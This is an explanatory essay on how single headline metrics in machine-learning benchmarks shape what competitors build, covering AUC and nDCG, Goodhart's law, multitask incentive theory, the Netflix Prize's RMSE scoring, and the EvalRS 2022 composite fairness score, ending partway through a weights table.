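# How single headline metrics in benchmarks and challenges steer the systems that get built

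## What a headline metric is and why competitors follow it

A machine-learning benchmark is a standard test for comparing different people's systems, with a fixed task, fixed data and a fixed scoring rule. A challenge is a benchmark run as a contest, with a deadline and usually a prize. Both generally rank entrants by a single number, the headline metric. Organizers may hope for many other qualities, but only the headline metric affects an entrant's rank, so most of the entrants' work goes into improving it.

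For a narrow goal this does little harm. A number can capture fairly well how closely a program predicts people's film ratings. Fairness between groups, a well-informed public and less hostility between political camps are much harder to measure, so organizers with such goals have to pick a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. Entrants then try to improve their scores on the proxy, whatever goal the organizers announced.

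### The parts of a challenge and where they came from

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four components of a benchmark: a learning problem that defines what to predict, a dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks entries by score. In a typical challenge, the organizers publish the training data with the correct answers but withhold the answers for the rest, called the held-out test set. Teams build systems from the training data and submit predictions for the test cases. A program compares these predictions with the hidden answers and posts the result on the leaderboard. The best-known example is the Netflix Prize, which offered a million dollars for better predictions of film ratings.

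The format grew out of US government research on speech and language. Freiesleben and Zezulka, drawing on accounts by the linguist Mark Liberman and the statistician David Donoho, date it to the late 1980s, when the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) adopted what Liberman calls the Common Task Framework. In Liberman's account, John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, attacked machine translation and speech recognition in the 1960s as fields that won money by promising a great deal and showing little, and US funding for both dried up from 1975 to 1986. Charles Wayne, a DARPA program manager, revived it by proposing research whose results funders could check, with shared data, a score defined in advance and a neutral agency to do the scoring. Many researchers disliked the tests at first, but people who had objected to two tests a year were eventually testing their own systems every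 hour.

A headline metric is appealing because comparing two systems takes almost no effort once the data and the scoring program exist. The loser also has little room to argue, since nobody's judgment affects the result after the organizers have set the rules. According to Liberman, error rates fall by a steady percentage each year until they level off, mostly through many small improvements. But some gains have been large. On ImageNet, a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 classes, the reported error rate fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 3.57 percent in 2015. The 2012 winner, a neural network called AlexNet, beat its rivals by about 11 percentage points and helped turn the field toward deep learning. John Jumper and Demis Hassabis won a share of a Nobel Prize in 2024 for protein-structure models that had far outperformed all earlier methods in a challenge dating back to 1994.

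Success of this kind has made the number matter even where there is no prize. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, objects that machine-learning researchers now judge a contribution mainly by its effect on a single score, and that this makes it hard to tell why a method works. Diaz-Rodriguez still credits benchmarks with showing where a method works and how well.

### What two common metrics count

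Two metrics are common in challenges for recommender systems, which choose the articles, films or products to show a person. For example, a news site might offer a reader four articles, of which the reader clicks two. A recommender that does not know about the clicks might score each article and sort the four by score, placing the clicked articles first and third.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that a system scores a random positive case (here, a clicked article) above a random negative one. If a system ranks four articles and the reader clicks the first and third, there are four pairs of clicked and unclicked articles. The first article ranks above both unclicked ones, but the third ranks above only the fourth. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect order gives 1.

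The other metric, nDCG@k ("normalized discounted cumulative gain"), covers only the first k places of the list and gives more credit for relevant items near the top. In its simplest form, a relevant item in place i earns 1/log₂(i + 1), which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third. The score is the sum of these credits divided by the highest sum that any ordering could reach. With k = 3, the example list earns 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 out of a possible 1.63, so its nDCG@3 is 0.92.

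| Places of the two clicked articles | AUC | nDCG@3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

The bottom two rows have the same AUC but different nDCG@3, so a team has a reason to prefer one list over the other in an nDCG@3 contest but not in an AUC contest. Neither metric takes into account what the articles are about. Replacing a report on the city budget with celebrity gossip would change neither score if the clicks stayed in the same places.

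### Effort, selection and exploitation

A metric steers a contest most obviously by directing effort, since people work on whatever raises the score. But it would steer the outcome even if nobody tried to raise their score. If a hundred teams built whatever they pleased, the leaderboard would still draw attention to the entries that happened to score well, and other people would copy them. Dropout and batch normalization, two techniques for training neural networks, caught on because they raised scores on ImageNet.

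Luck also influences which model ranks first. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models to predict how children in a long-running US survey had fared by age 15. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when analysts redrew the test set at random from the same data, the top model for school grades changed in more than half of the draws.

Entrants can also exploit flaws in the measure itself. The ImageNet contest let a system make five guesses per photograph and counted the answer as correct if any guess matched the official label. This was sensible, because about a fifth of the images have several plausible labels. But Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that for a picture of a miniature schnauzer, the guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" earn full marks, while a list with two other breeds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier and two objects from the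 street scene behind the dog earns nothing. A measure of variety in recommendations is even easier to exploit, since a random list scores very well on it. Such an entry is a degenerate solution, one that scores well in a trivial way that defeats the measure's purpose. The extreme case is outright cheating, as when a South Carolina teacher gave students the answers to a statewide test to improve the teacher's own performance rating, an example the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) cite in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*.

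These mechanisms need different remedies. A larger test set makes lucky winners rarer, and a better-written rule closes a loophole, but neither gets competitors to work on a quality that nobody scores.

People often treat all of this as an example of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart was writing in the 1970s about targets for the money supply. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) reproduces his version, which is that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" once somebody uses it to control events. The familiar wording comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an essay by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

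ImageNet was a target for years and systems still got better at recognizing images, so the slogan is too strong if taken literally. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) discusses a mathematical result that helps identify when pursuing a higher score stops improving quality. The result treats each system's score as its true quality plus a discrepancy. If large discrepancies are rare enough, high scorers are mostly good systems. But if a few systems can have enormous discrepancies, they fill the top of the ranking, and past some point a higher score brings no further gain in quality. In the worst case, which the paper calls strong Goodhart, quality falls as the score rises. Which case a given contest resembles is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on how easily an entrant can raise its score with a trick.

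### Why unscored work loses out

Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of the effort problem describes a principal, who pays, and an agent, who divides attention among several tasks. The principal cannot observe the agent's attention directly, only signals of it, and some tasks produce no usable signal. Their opening example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favor of the basic skills on the test. In the model both can be right, because pay for results both motivates work and moves attention from one duty to another.

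With two tasks, of which the principal can measure only one (but that one exactly), their formula for the best rate of pay on the measured task reduces to

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ is what a little more effort on the measured task is worth to the principal, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the agent's costs, is the amount of effort that leaves the unmeasured task for each unit that the pay adds to the measured one. So the principal should reward measured work at its own worth minus the worth of the work it displaces, and if it displaces enough, the right reward is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a homeowner who hires a contractor. The homeowner can check whether the job finishes on time but cannot measure care and attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. Any bonus for punctuality would draw all of the contractor's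 attention to it, so a flat fee is best.

An evaluation rule in machine learning works much like such a contract. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) makes this comparison explicitly, describing an evaluator who announces a rule and the people being evaluated, who put their effort where it improves their result.

In a hypothetical example, a team has 100 hours to divide between making its recommender accurate and making its recommendations diverse. Each quality equals the square root of the hours spent on it, so each additional hour adds less than the one before, and the value to society is the sum of the two. If the organizers score only accuracy, the team spends all 100 hours on it, and the value to society is √100 + √0 = 10. An even split would give √50 + √50, or about 14.1. Moving one hour from accuracy to diversity would lower accuracy by about 0.05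 and raise diversity by 1, but the team will not do it because only the loss in accuracy affects its score.

Now let the organizers use a composite score, which combines several measures in one number, with a weight of 0.9 on accuracy and 0.1 on diversity. The team will shift hours until the last one adds as much to the score in either use:

0.9 / (2√a) = 0.1 / (2√d),

where a and d are the hours for accuracy and diversity. It follows that √a is nine times √d, and a is 81 times d. Diversity gets 100/82, or about 1.2 hours, and society gets 9.9 + 1.1 = 11.0. A tenth of the weight has bought little more than a hundredth of the time. A quarter of the weight would buy 10 hours and a total of 12.6, and only equal weights reach 14.1.

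| What the organizers score | Hours on accuracy | Hours on diversity | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 100 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 0.9 accuracy, 0.1 diversity | 98.8 | 1.2 | 11.0 |
| 0.75 accuracy, 0.25 diversity | 90 | 10 | 12.6 |
| Equal weights | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |

The numbers depend on several assumptions. The team cares only about its score and knows how much an hour of work will yield. Work on one quality neither helps nor hurts the other, whereas in a real recommender more diversity may well reduce accuracy. The organizers can measure diversity exactly, and nobody can fake it. The numbers also depend on the square root, which makes the first hour on diversity so productive that the team spends some time on it at any positive weight. If every hour yielded the same amount, the team would spend no time on diversity with weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

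Adding the two qualities together also makes neglecting one of them look less harmful than it could be. If society valued their product instead, as it might if a recommender without any diversity were useless, accuracy alone would be worth 0, the 0.9 and 0.1 weights about 11, and an even split 50. The example also fixes the total at 100 hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom let the agent choose how much to work in total, so incentives can increase effort as well as redirect it. Without a score to compete on, a team might not take part at all.

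A contest cannot use a flat fee because it needs a number to rank entries. Two other remedies in the 1991 article apply better to contests. One is to restrict what the agent may do instead of paying for it. For example, a challenge could require every entry to reach a minimum level of diversity. The other is to give the easily measured and the hard-to-measure tasks to different people, which in effect means running separate contests and judging them differently.

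There is less evidence from actual contests than there is theory. Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *Performance Manipulation*, treat a challenge as a problem of this type, in which the host sees a score but not the mix of work behind it. They separate creative effort, such as devising a new method, from mechanistic effort, such as trying out long lists of settings. They had a language model count techniques of both kinds in nearly 1,500 scripts from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. Stronger contestants had an AUC roughly 4 percent higher than weaker ones. They used between one and a half times and twice as many creative techniques, depending on the comparison, and about the same number of mechanistic ones.

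So the score did distinguish the stronger contestants. In the model of Qiu and colleagues, though, competition pushes weaker contestants to do more mechanistic work than they would otherwise, and once AI makes that work easy enough, everyone relies on it and the score no longer separates strong contestants from weak ones. The contests in the data took place before ChatGPT, so the data can't be used to test that prediction. The number of techniques is also a rough measure of effort, and the study examines how people raise a score rather than what they neglect while doing so.

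### When a score supports a claim about a goal

Psychologists have long used validity theory to work out what they can conclude from a test score. Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt it to benchmarks. They argue that a score by itself measures performance on one dataset and one learning problem, and that larger claims require additional assumptions, with more needed as the claim grows.

Suppose a recommender wins a news challenge with the highest AUC, and its makers say that it keeps readers well informed and that newspapers should adopt it. First, the score has to hold for new clicks from the same source. Checking this requires enough test data, drawn independently from the same population and not used to build the system. The system also has to do well on related data, such as clicks from other newspapers, and its AUC has to indicate how it would do on other reasonable metrics. For the claim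 about informing readers, the learning problem also has to describe the task, the data have to represent it, and the metric has to reflect success at it. Predicting clicks is a doubtful description of informing people, and more test data would not change that. To justify the advice to newspapers, choosing by this score also has to serve their purpose, treat groups of readers fairly, and avoid the kind of damage to the wider system that occurs in schools when a test changes what teachers teach.

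ImageNet shows that the early steps can be reasonably reliable. When researchers rebuilt its test set from scratch, systems scored 11 to 14 percent worse but kept the same order, and ImageNet rankings also carried over to other image-classification tasks. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that the rankings deserve more trust than the absolute scores. The rankings are therefore useful for finding out which system classifies images better, but for a societal goal the weak point is a later step, from the metric to the task.

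Evidence for that step can also become outdated. Organizers might find that existing recommenders with more clicks also leave readers better informed, and choose AUC on that basis. But nobody built those recommenders to win an AUC contest. The organizers need the relationship to hold for the entries at the top of the leaderboard, whose makers had every reason to pursue clicks in whatever way was easiest.

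## The Netflix Prize and rating-prediction error

In 2006 Netflix rented out DVDs by mail and recommended films using Cinematch, an in-house system that predicted how many stars, from one to five, a customer would give a film. To improve its recommendations, the company offered a million dollars to whoever could make the predictions 10 percent more accurate, and more than 5,000 teams registered, according to Jannach, Resnick, Tuzhilin and colleagues (2016), in *Recommender Systems*. The contest ran for almost three years. Much of the later argument about the prize concerns how much predicting a rating differs from choosing a film for somebody.

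### The rules and the result

Netflix gave entrants more than 100 million dated ratings of nearly 18,000 titles by over 480,000 anonymous customers (Netflix, 2006). It held out another 2.8 million ratings as the test set. For each of these, entrants saw the customer, title and date, and had to predict the star rating.

The headline metric was the root mean squared error, or RMSE:

RMSE = √[ (1/n) × Σ (predicted rating − true rating)² ]

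Root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared prediction error. It is measured in stars, and lower is better. Because the errors are squared, one error of two stars adds as much to the total as four errors of one star. Predicting each film's average rating for every user gives an RMSE of about 1.05. Cinematch scored 0.9525, and the million-dollar prize required 0.8572, which is less than a tenth of a star lower.

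Only rating-prediction error counted toward the prize. Netflix reserved the right to run other tests on the entries, but the rules barred the results from affecting the prize. The judges' only task was to check that a winner's code could have produced the winning predictions. To keep teams from winning by tuning their entries to the leaderboard, Netflix split the held-out ratings at random into a "quiz" half and a "test" half, and made each team wait a week between submissions. It posted scores only for the quiz half and awarded the prize on the test half.

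Entrants matched Cinematch within a week and were halfway to the target within a month, but then progress slowed. An improvement of 8.43 percent won the first annual Progress Prize of $50,000 in 2007, and the last percentage point and a half took two more years. On July 26, 2009, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, a merger of leading teams, submitted predictions with a test RMSE of 0.8567, an improvement of 10.06 percent. Twenty minutes later a rival coalition, The Ensemble, submitted predictions with the same test RMSE to four decimal places. Under the rules, a tie went to the earlier submission.

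Rating predictions may have had little room to improve beyond the 10 percent target, which *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012) puts close to the best that anyone can reach on this data. Amatriain, writing from inside Netflix, gives a likely reason in *Big & Personal* (2013): people rate inconsistently, and no system can predict the part of a rating that is noise.

### Matrix factorization

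The ratings form a table with a row for each customer and a column for each film. About 99 percent of the cells are empty, and the task is to fill some of them in. The most successful single approach was matrix factorization. Koren, Bell and Volinsky, who all belonged to the winning team, explain it step by step in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (2009).

The method first estimates a rating from averages. In one example, the average rating over all films is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 stars more than that, and a critical customer named Joe tends to give 0.3 stars less. The first estimate of Joe's rating for *Titanic* is therefore 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars.

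The second step adjusts the first estimate for the customer's taste. The program describes every film by a short list of numbers, typically 20 to 100, and every customer by a list of the same length. A film's numbers are its positions on scales such as serious to escapist, and a customer's numbers measure how much that person likes films at one end or the other. The program multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums the products to get the correction. In an invented example with two scales, *Titanic* has the values 0.6 and 0.5, and Joe has −0.5 and 0.4. The correction is 0.6 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 0.4 = −0.1, which lowers the prediction to 3.8.

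The program learns these numbers itself. It starts with arbitrary ones and goes through the known ratings one at a time. If Joe gave *Titanic* 4 stars, the prediction is 0.2 too low, so the program moves each list toward the other in proportion to that error. With a step size of 0.1, *Titanic* moves to 0.59 and 0.508 and Joe to −0.488 and 0.41, which raises the prediction to 3.82. After many passes through the data, the lists change very little. A penalty on large numbers keeps the program from memorizing the ratings of people who have rated only a few films.

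The scales the program finds often make sense. On the Netflix data, one ran from lowbrow comedies and horror films to serious dramas with strong female leads, although the program had no information about genre. The researcher Simon Funk popularized the step-by-step procedure in a blog post early in the contest, and other teams built on it.

### Learning from the dates

Entrants also found that modelling when people entered ratings improved their predictions. Koren's (2009) paper on the winning entry, *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*, describes a series of models that contain no information about whether a particular person likes a particular kind of film. The first lets a film's average rating change about every ten weeks. It also lets a customer's average drift over the years and jump on single days, because the ratings that people give on one day tend to cluster around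 one value. Its RMSE is 0.9605 on the quiz half. Letting use of the rating scale vary by customer and by day lowers this to 0.9555.

The next addition came from colleagues on the team, who had noticed that the number of films a customer rates in a day helps predict the ratings. Koren's theory is that people who rate in bulk often do so long after watching. Those who liked a film remember it and rate it highly, while those who disliked it have forgotten it and leave it out. In his account, the reverse happens with notoriously bad films. Letting each film's average depend on this count cut the RMSE to 0.9278, below Cinematch's 0.9514 on the same ratings. By the contest's measure, a model that did not account for personal taste therefore beat Netflix's working recommender, even though, as Koren points out, such a model "cannot yield personalized recommendations on its own".

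This work may still have been useful. Koren argues that accounting for moods and rating habits leaves a cleaner record of taste. On this view, modeling the date effects mainly cleans the data. Consistent with this, most of the gain from the daily count disappeared when the team added it to a model that already included taste.

Entrants also had information that a live recommender lacks. Neal Lathia, a recommender researcher, pointed out in *Discussing the Netflix Prize* (2009) that the test set listed which films each person had rated and when. Netflix has to make its suggestions before it knows whether somebody will watch or rate a film. Koren's team improved its score by using the fact that a customer had rated a film, even when the film was in the test set and its stars were hidden, which the rules allowed.

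### Why squared error rewards blending

The winning entry was not one model but a blend of hundreds, which combined their predictions into one. Suppose a customer's true rating is 4, one model predicts 4.8 and another 3.6. Their squared errors are 0.64 and 0.16. The average of the two predictions is 4.2, whose squared error is only 0.04. For any two predictions,

squared error of the average = average of the squared errors − (half the difference between the predictions)².

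Here that is 0.40 − 0.36 = 0.04. The last term is never negative, so the averaged prediction never does worse than the two models do on average, and it does better whenever they disagree. It can still do worse than the better model. To avoid this, teams fitted the weights to known ratings, which let them give a weak model a small weight and still use whatever it added.

Amatriain and Basilico (2012), in *Netflix Recommendations*, report the prediction errors of the two best models in the first Progress Prize entry. Matrix factorization alone had an error of 0.8914, and a restricted Boltzmann machine, a neural network with a layer of hidden on-off units, had an error of 0.8990. A weighted sum of the two had an error of 0.88, so adding the weaker model reduced the error by a little over 1 percent. If the weights were about equal, these figures imply that the two models' errors had a correlation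 of roughly 0.93. The models mostly made the same mistakes, partly because neither could predict the noise in the ratings, but combining them still improved the predictions.

The rules did not penalize complexity, so any model that differed a little from the others was worth adding to the blend. The first Progress Prize entry combined 107 algorithms and took more than 2,000 hours of work. By 2009, Koren reported that perfecting a single model no longer contributed meaningfully to the blend. The team instead improved the blending itself, using a long series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the ones before. It also included two of the models that ignored personal taste. Blending gave rivals a reason to merge as well, because combining models that made different mistakes could reduce the overall error. Similar large ensembles later won recommendation contests scored by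 AUC too.

| Model | RMSE | Includes personal taste |
|---|---|---|
| Film, customer and date effects | 0.9605 | No |
| The same, with a varying rating scale | 0.9555 | No |
| Cinematch | 0.9514 | Yes |
| Date effects plus number of ratings that day | 0.9278 | No |
| Restricted Boltzmann machine | 0.8990 | Yes |
| Matrix factorization | 0.8914 | Yes |
| Blend of the two models above | 0.88 | Yes |
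| Winning blend of hundreds of models | 0.8554 | Yes |

The winner's figure in the table is for the quiz half, and so are those for Cinematch and the date models.

### Low error and good recommendations

A system that predicts ratings more accurately can still recommend worse films. Suppose a customer would give film A five stars and film B four, and the system can recommend only one.

| | Film A | Film B | RMSE | Film recommended |
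|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rating | 5 | 4 | | |
| First system | 4.4 | 4.5 | 0.55 | B |
| Second system | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.00 | A |

The first system's errors are 0.6 and 0.5, so its RMSE is √[(0.36 + 0.25)/2], or 0.55. The second system rates both films one star too low, so its RMSE is 1. But because its error is the same for both films, it still ranks them correctly and recommends the right one. The first system would have easily beaten it in the Netflix Prize.

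RMSE also counts errors that no customer would notice. Jannach and colleagues observe that a service never shows people the films it expects them to dislike, so it hardly matters whether the correct prediction for such a film is one star or three. A post from the contest years in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, compares two one-star errors that raise RMSE by the same amount. Predicting 3.5 for a film that the customer would give 4.5 may keep a favorite from being recommended, while predicting 2.5 for one the customer would give 3.5 does little harm.

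The held-out ratings also did not represent the choices a recommender faces. People mostly watch films they expect to like, and they are more likely to rate a film if they loved or hated it. Jannach and colleagues cite a music study in which listeners' ratings of randomly assigned songs were distributed very differently from their ratings of songs they had picked. A system can therefore do well on the ratings people chose to enter but badly on films they have never considered, which are the ones it has to recommend.

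The average error over millions of ratings can fall a great deal while particular films stay as hard to predict as ever. During the contest, entrants complained about *Napoleon Dynamite*, an offbeat comedy that people tended to love or hate, and about other polarizing titles such as *Fahrenheit 9/11*. Slee (2009), in *Netflix Prize*, found that the winning predictions had an RMSE of 1.19 for *Napoleon Dynamite*, the highest of any film with more than 50,000 ratings. That error was about as high as it had been after two years of competition.

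In *Performance of Recommender Algorithms on Top-n Recommendation Tasks*, Cremonesi, Koren and Turrin (2010) tested whether algorithms with lower RMSE recommend better items. Koren's own team had won the Netflix Prize on RMSE. They judged algorithms by whether they put appealing items in the first few places, because many commercial services show customers a few best bets and no predicted ratings. Lower RMSE often did not lead to better lists. A list of popular films, the same for everyone, beat some common methods and came close to sophisticated ones.

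*GAPfm* (2013) measures the gap on the Netflix data. It compares a new method, trained directly to rank films well, with several others, including SVD++, a form of matrix factorization that had done very well in the contest. The new method beat all of them by more than 30 percent on the share of relevant films in the top five, and by 15 percent on nDCG@5. The exact margins deserve some caution because the method's inventors have an interest in its success, but the direction agrees with the 2010 result. The problem lies more in the training target than in matrix factorization itself, since the same kind of model ranks better when it is trained to place the films a person prefers above the others than when it is trained in the standard way.

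### What Netflix used and what it optimized next

Netflix used two algorithms from the contest but not the final blend, according to a post by Amatriain and Basilico. FlowingData (2012), a statistics blog, quoted the post on the final blend and wrote that the company "never integrated the algorithm into production". That is correct for the blend, but the popular story that Netflix paid a million dollars for an algorithm and never used it omits the two algorithms it did use.

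Netflix received the source code for all 107 algorithms in the 2007 Progress Prize entry and took the best two, a matrix factorization model and a restricted Boltzmann machine. Its engineers had to adapt them because the originals could handle 100 million ratings, not the more than 5 billion the company had, and could not adjust as customers added new ratings. Both were still running in 2012. Netflix said in its 2009 announcement of the award that it was already using innovations from the Progress Prize winners, and *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) confirms that algorithms from the contest were still predicting ratings there six years later.

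Amatriain and Basilico write that Netflix tested some of the new methods in the final blend on recorded data and found that the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort" of running them in the live service. The two-model blend had already brought the error from about 0.95 to 0.88, and the hundreds of models added later reduced it by roughly another 0.025. That reduction could win a contestant the million-dollar prize, but it was a small gain for Netflix and would have taken a lot of maintenance.

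Netflix began streaming in 2007, a year into the contest. DVD customers chose films days before watching them, and a star rating was the main sign that they had watched at all. Streaming customers wanted something to watch immediately, and Netflix could see what they played and whether they finished it. By 2012 it gave the highest scores to the titles a member was most likely to "play and enjoy". The predicted rating, which the Netflix Prize had focused on, had become one of many inputs to this ranking. Amatriain describes a basic version that adds up a film's popularity and its predicted rating, each multiplied by a weight learned from past behavior.

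Netflix also changed how it judged improvements. According to Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, it tried new algorithms on recorded data first, then tested them live on some members to see whether those members watched more and kept their subscriptions. The algorithm behind the "Top Picks" row had its own measures, which covered only the top of the list. These measures are still proxies. Amatriain and Basilico state the business objective as satisfaction and retention, which they say correlate well with how much people watch, but a member can watch a lot without being satisfied. Unlike RMSE, though, the new measures record what happens after a recommendation.

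In 2017 Netflix replaced star ratings with thumbs up or thumbs down, a change it announced in *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*. In tests the year before with hundreds of thousands of users, users gave 200 percent more ratings with thumbs than with stars, according to *Netflix Is Replacing Star Ratings With Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down* (Samuelson, 2017).

### Koren's defence and the view from 2025

Criticism of the contest began long before it ended. Lemire's 2007 blog post *Netflix* questioned whether the competition was good science and dismissed the pursuit of accuracy on some metric as a game that "got old circa 2000". Another reader called the leading entry a hodgepodge that would not carry over to other problems.

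Koren, then on the leading team, replied in the comments that the methods from before 2006 had turned out to be the old ones, since competitors soon found that they could not get much further with them. He said that the new methods were general, that nearly all of them could handle very large datasets, and that a company like Netflix could improve them further with its own data. He also defended RMSE as an excellent choice, arguing that the square root makes progress look smaller than it is and that, in the team's studies, an 8 percent drop in RMSE meant a very significant improvement in the first few recommendations.

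The point about the methods has held up well. Netflix used two of them for years, and carefully tuned matrix factorization still competes with newer neural networks on the modest-sized datasets common in research. The defence of RMSE is weaker. It rested on the team's own measurements, and in 2010 Koren, Cremonesi and Turrin found that a lower RMSE often did not produce better lists. The two findings are compatible, because a large drop in error, such as the one between Cinematch and the first Progress Prize winner, may well improve recommendations, while the hundredths of a star that separated the later entries could make almost no difference to a viewer.

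Jannach and colleagues think the Netflix Prize "undoubtedly pushed recommender systems research forward" but partly overshadowed other problems, such as recommending something new or making a varied list. They also think the ready-made dataset and scoring method may have drawn researchers away from asking how useful recommendations are.

*We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (Said, Pera and Ekstrand, 2025) is harsher, though it criticizes the field more than the contest. It repeats Amatriain's 2011 complaint that star ratings only put films in order, while RMSE treats the step from one star to two as equal to the step from four to five. Researchers have since largely moved to ranking measures such as nDCG, but Said and colleagues argue that most still try to raise a score on old data, which rewards a system for finding what people found anyway. The paper is openly a provocation, but it draws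 on a systematic review of research on recommender evaluation from 2017 to 2022. Even among the reviewed papers, which were about evaluating recommenders, 32 percent used a single metric, and many still included RMSE or a closely related metric.

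## EvalRS 2022: accuracy and fairness combined in one score

The Netflix Prize was criticized for scoring only accuracy, and an obvious response is to score other qualities too. EvalRS 2022, a music recommendation challenge at the computing conference CIKM, combined nine measures of accuracy, fairness and variety into one score. More than 150 people in 50 teams took part. Chia, Attanasio and colleagues, who organized the challenge, named the scoring method as its main weakness in *E Pluribus Unum* (2023).

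### The nine measures

The data came from Last.fm, a service that logs the music its users play. It covered 119,555 users, who had played 820,998 songs a total of about 38 million times. The organizers hid one song from each user's history, and a system had to recommend 100 songs to each user. Entrants supplied the code to train their system, and a standard program trained and tested it on four random samples of the data. The program averaged the results so that one lucky sample would count for less.

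Two of the measures concerned accuracy. The hit rate is the share of users whose hidden song appears among their 100 recommendations. The mean reciprocal rank is the average across users of 1 divided by the hidden song's position in the list, or zero if the song is missing. Both were bound to be low, since a random list would contain the hidden song for only about one user in 8,200.

The other seven were beyond-accuracy metrics, which measure qualities other than correct prediction. "Being less wrong" gave credit for a first recommendation that resembled the hidden song, and "latent diversity" rewarded lists of songs that differed from one another. Both compared songs using numerical representations learned from listening histories. The remaining five measured fairness between groups. Three grouped users by gender, country or how much they listened, and two grouped the hidden songs by track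 or artist popularity.

### Equal miss rates and the recommender that always misses

The fairness measure has the unwieldy name of miss rate equality difference, or MRED. A system's miss rate is 1 minus its hit rate. MRED compares each group's miss rate with the overall one:

MRED = −(average over groups of |group's miss rate − overall miss rate|).

Chia and colleagues print a sum instead of the average, but the published scores match an average. The minus sign makes higher scores better, and the highest possible score is zero.

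*Item-based Variational Auto-encoder for Fair Music Recommendation* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2022) describes, for example, an early model by one of the leading teams. The model missed 78.8 percent of hidden songs overall. From the least played to the most played group of tracks, its miss rates were 89.5, 78.7, 77.7 and 88.0 percent. These differ from the overall rate by 10.7, 0.1, 1.1 and 9.2 percentage points, or 5.3 on average, so the model's MRED for track popularity was −0.053.

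A recommender that never finds the hidden song has a miss rate of 100 percent in every group, so its MRED is zero, the best possible score, on all five fairness measures. A forecast that no released prisoner will reoffend is similarly degenerate, since it produces no false alarms in any group.

Even a system that sometimes finds the song can improve its MRED by missing more often. If it loses nine tenths of its hits at random, every group's hit rate and the differences between groups fall to a tenth of what they were. MRED then improves tenfold, although no group gets better recommendations.

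### How rescaling changes the weights

The organizers scored the challenge in two phases. In the first, they took a plain average of the nine measures, which gave the most influence to those that varied over the widest range. They discouraged entrants from reading much into the result. They mainly wanted data on how hard each measure was to improve.

In the second phase they rescaled each measure before combining them:

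rescaled score = (entry's score − baseline's score) / (best first-phase entry's score − baseline's score).

On this scale, 0 means no better than the baseline, a simple recommender that the organizers supplied, and 1 means as good as the best first-phase entry. The organizers then averaged the scores, giving slightly more weight to fairness and to the two behavioral tests (being less wrong and diversity) than to accuracy.

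A formula's nominal weights are the ones it states. A measure's effective weight is its influence on the ranking, which also depends on the measure's scale and on how much entrants' scores on it differ. Rescaling is meant to bring effective weights closer to nominal ones, but it can widen the gap if the baseline and the best entry have similar scores on a measure.

Suppose a contest scores only hit rate and MRED, with equal nominal weights. The baseline has a hit rate of 0.04 and an MRED of −0.010, and the best first-phase entry has a hit rate of 0.24. Entry A finds the hidden song for 20 percent of users and entry B for 5 percent, but B has smaller gaps between groups.

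| | Entry A | Entry B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| MRED | −0.009 | −0.007 |
| Rescaled hit rate | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Rescaled MRED if the best entry had −0.006 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Final score in that case | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Rescaled MRED if the best entry had −0.009 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Final score in that case | 0.90 | 1.53 |

A wins in the first case, where the baseline and the best entry are 0.004 apart on MRED. In the second case they are only 0.001 apart, so every improvement in MRED counts four times as much and B wins, although the recommendations and nominal weights are the same. Rescaled scores can exceed 1, so B can make up for its poor hit rate by far outperforming the best first-phase entry on fairness.

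Something similar happened in the real contest. *Track2Vec* (Du, Wang and Peng, 2022) describes the fourth-placed entry and gives category scores for it and the baseline. The nominal weights can be worked out from these scores, since weights of 0.25 for accuracy, 0.375 for fairness and 0.375 for the behavioral tests reproduce both totals. If the measures within a category counted equally, hit rate had a nominal weight of 0.125 and each fairness measure 0.075.

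The best evidence for the effective weights is the leaderboard in *Triplet Losses-based Matrix Factorization for Robust Recommendations* (Giobergia, 2022), which lists the scores of nine teams and the baseline on every measure. Fitting the scoring formula to these ten rows gives roughly the following values.

| Measure | Nominal weight | Points for an improvement of 0.001 | Points between the best and worst of the ten |
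|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.125 | 0.0005 | 0.01 |
| MRED, user activity | 0.075 | 0.014 | 0.3 |
| MRED, gender | 0.075 | 0.017 | 0.1 |
| MRED, country | 0.075 | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| MRED, track popularity | 0.075 | 0.08 | 1.6 |
| MRED, artist popularity | 0.075 | 0.26 | 1.6 |

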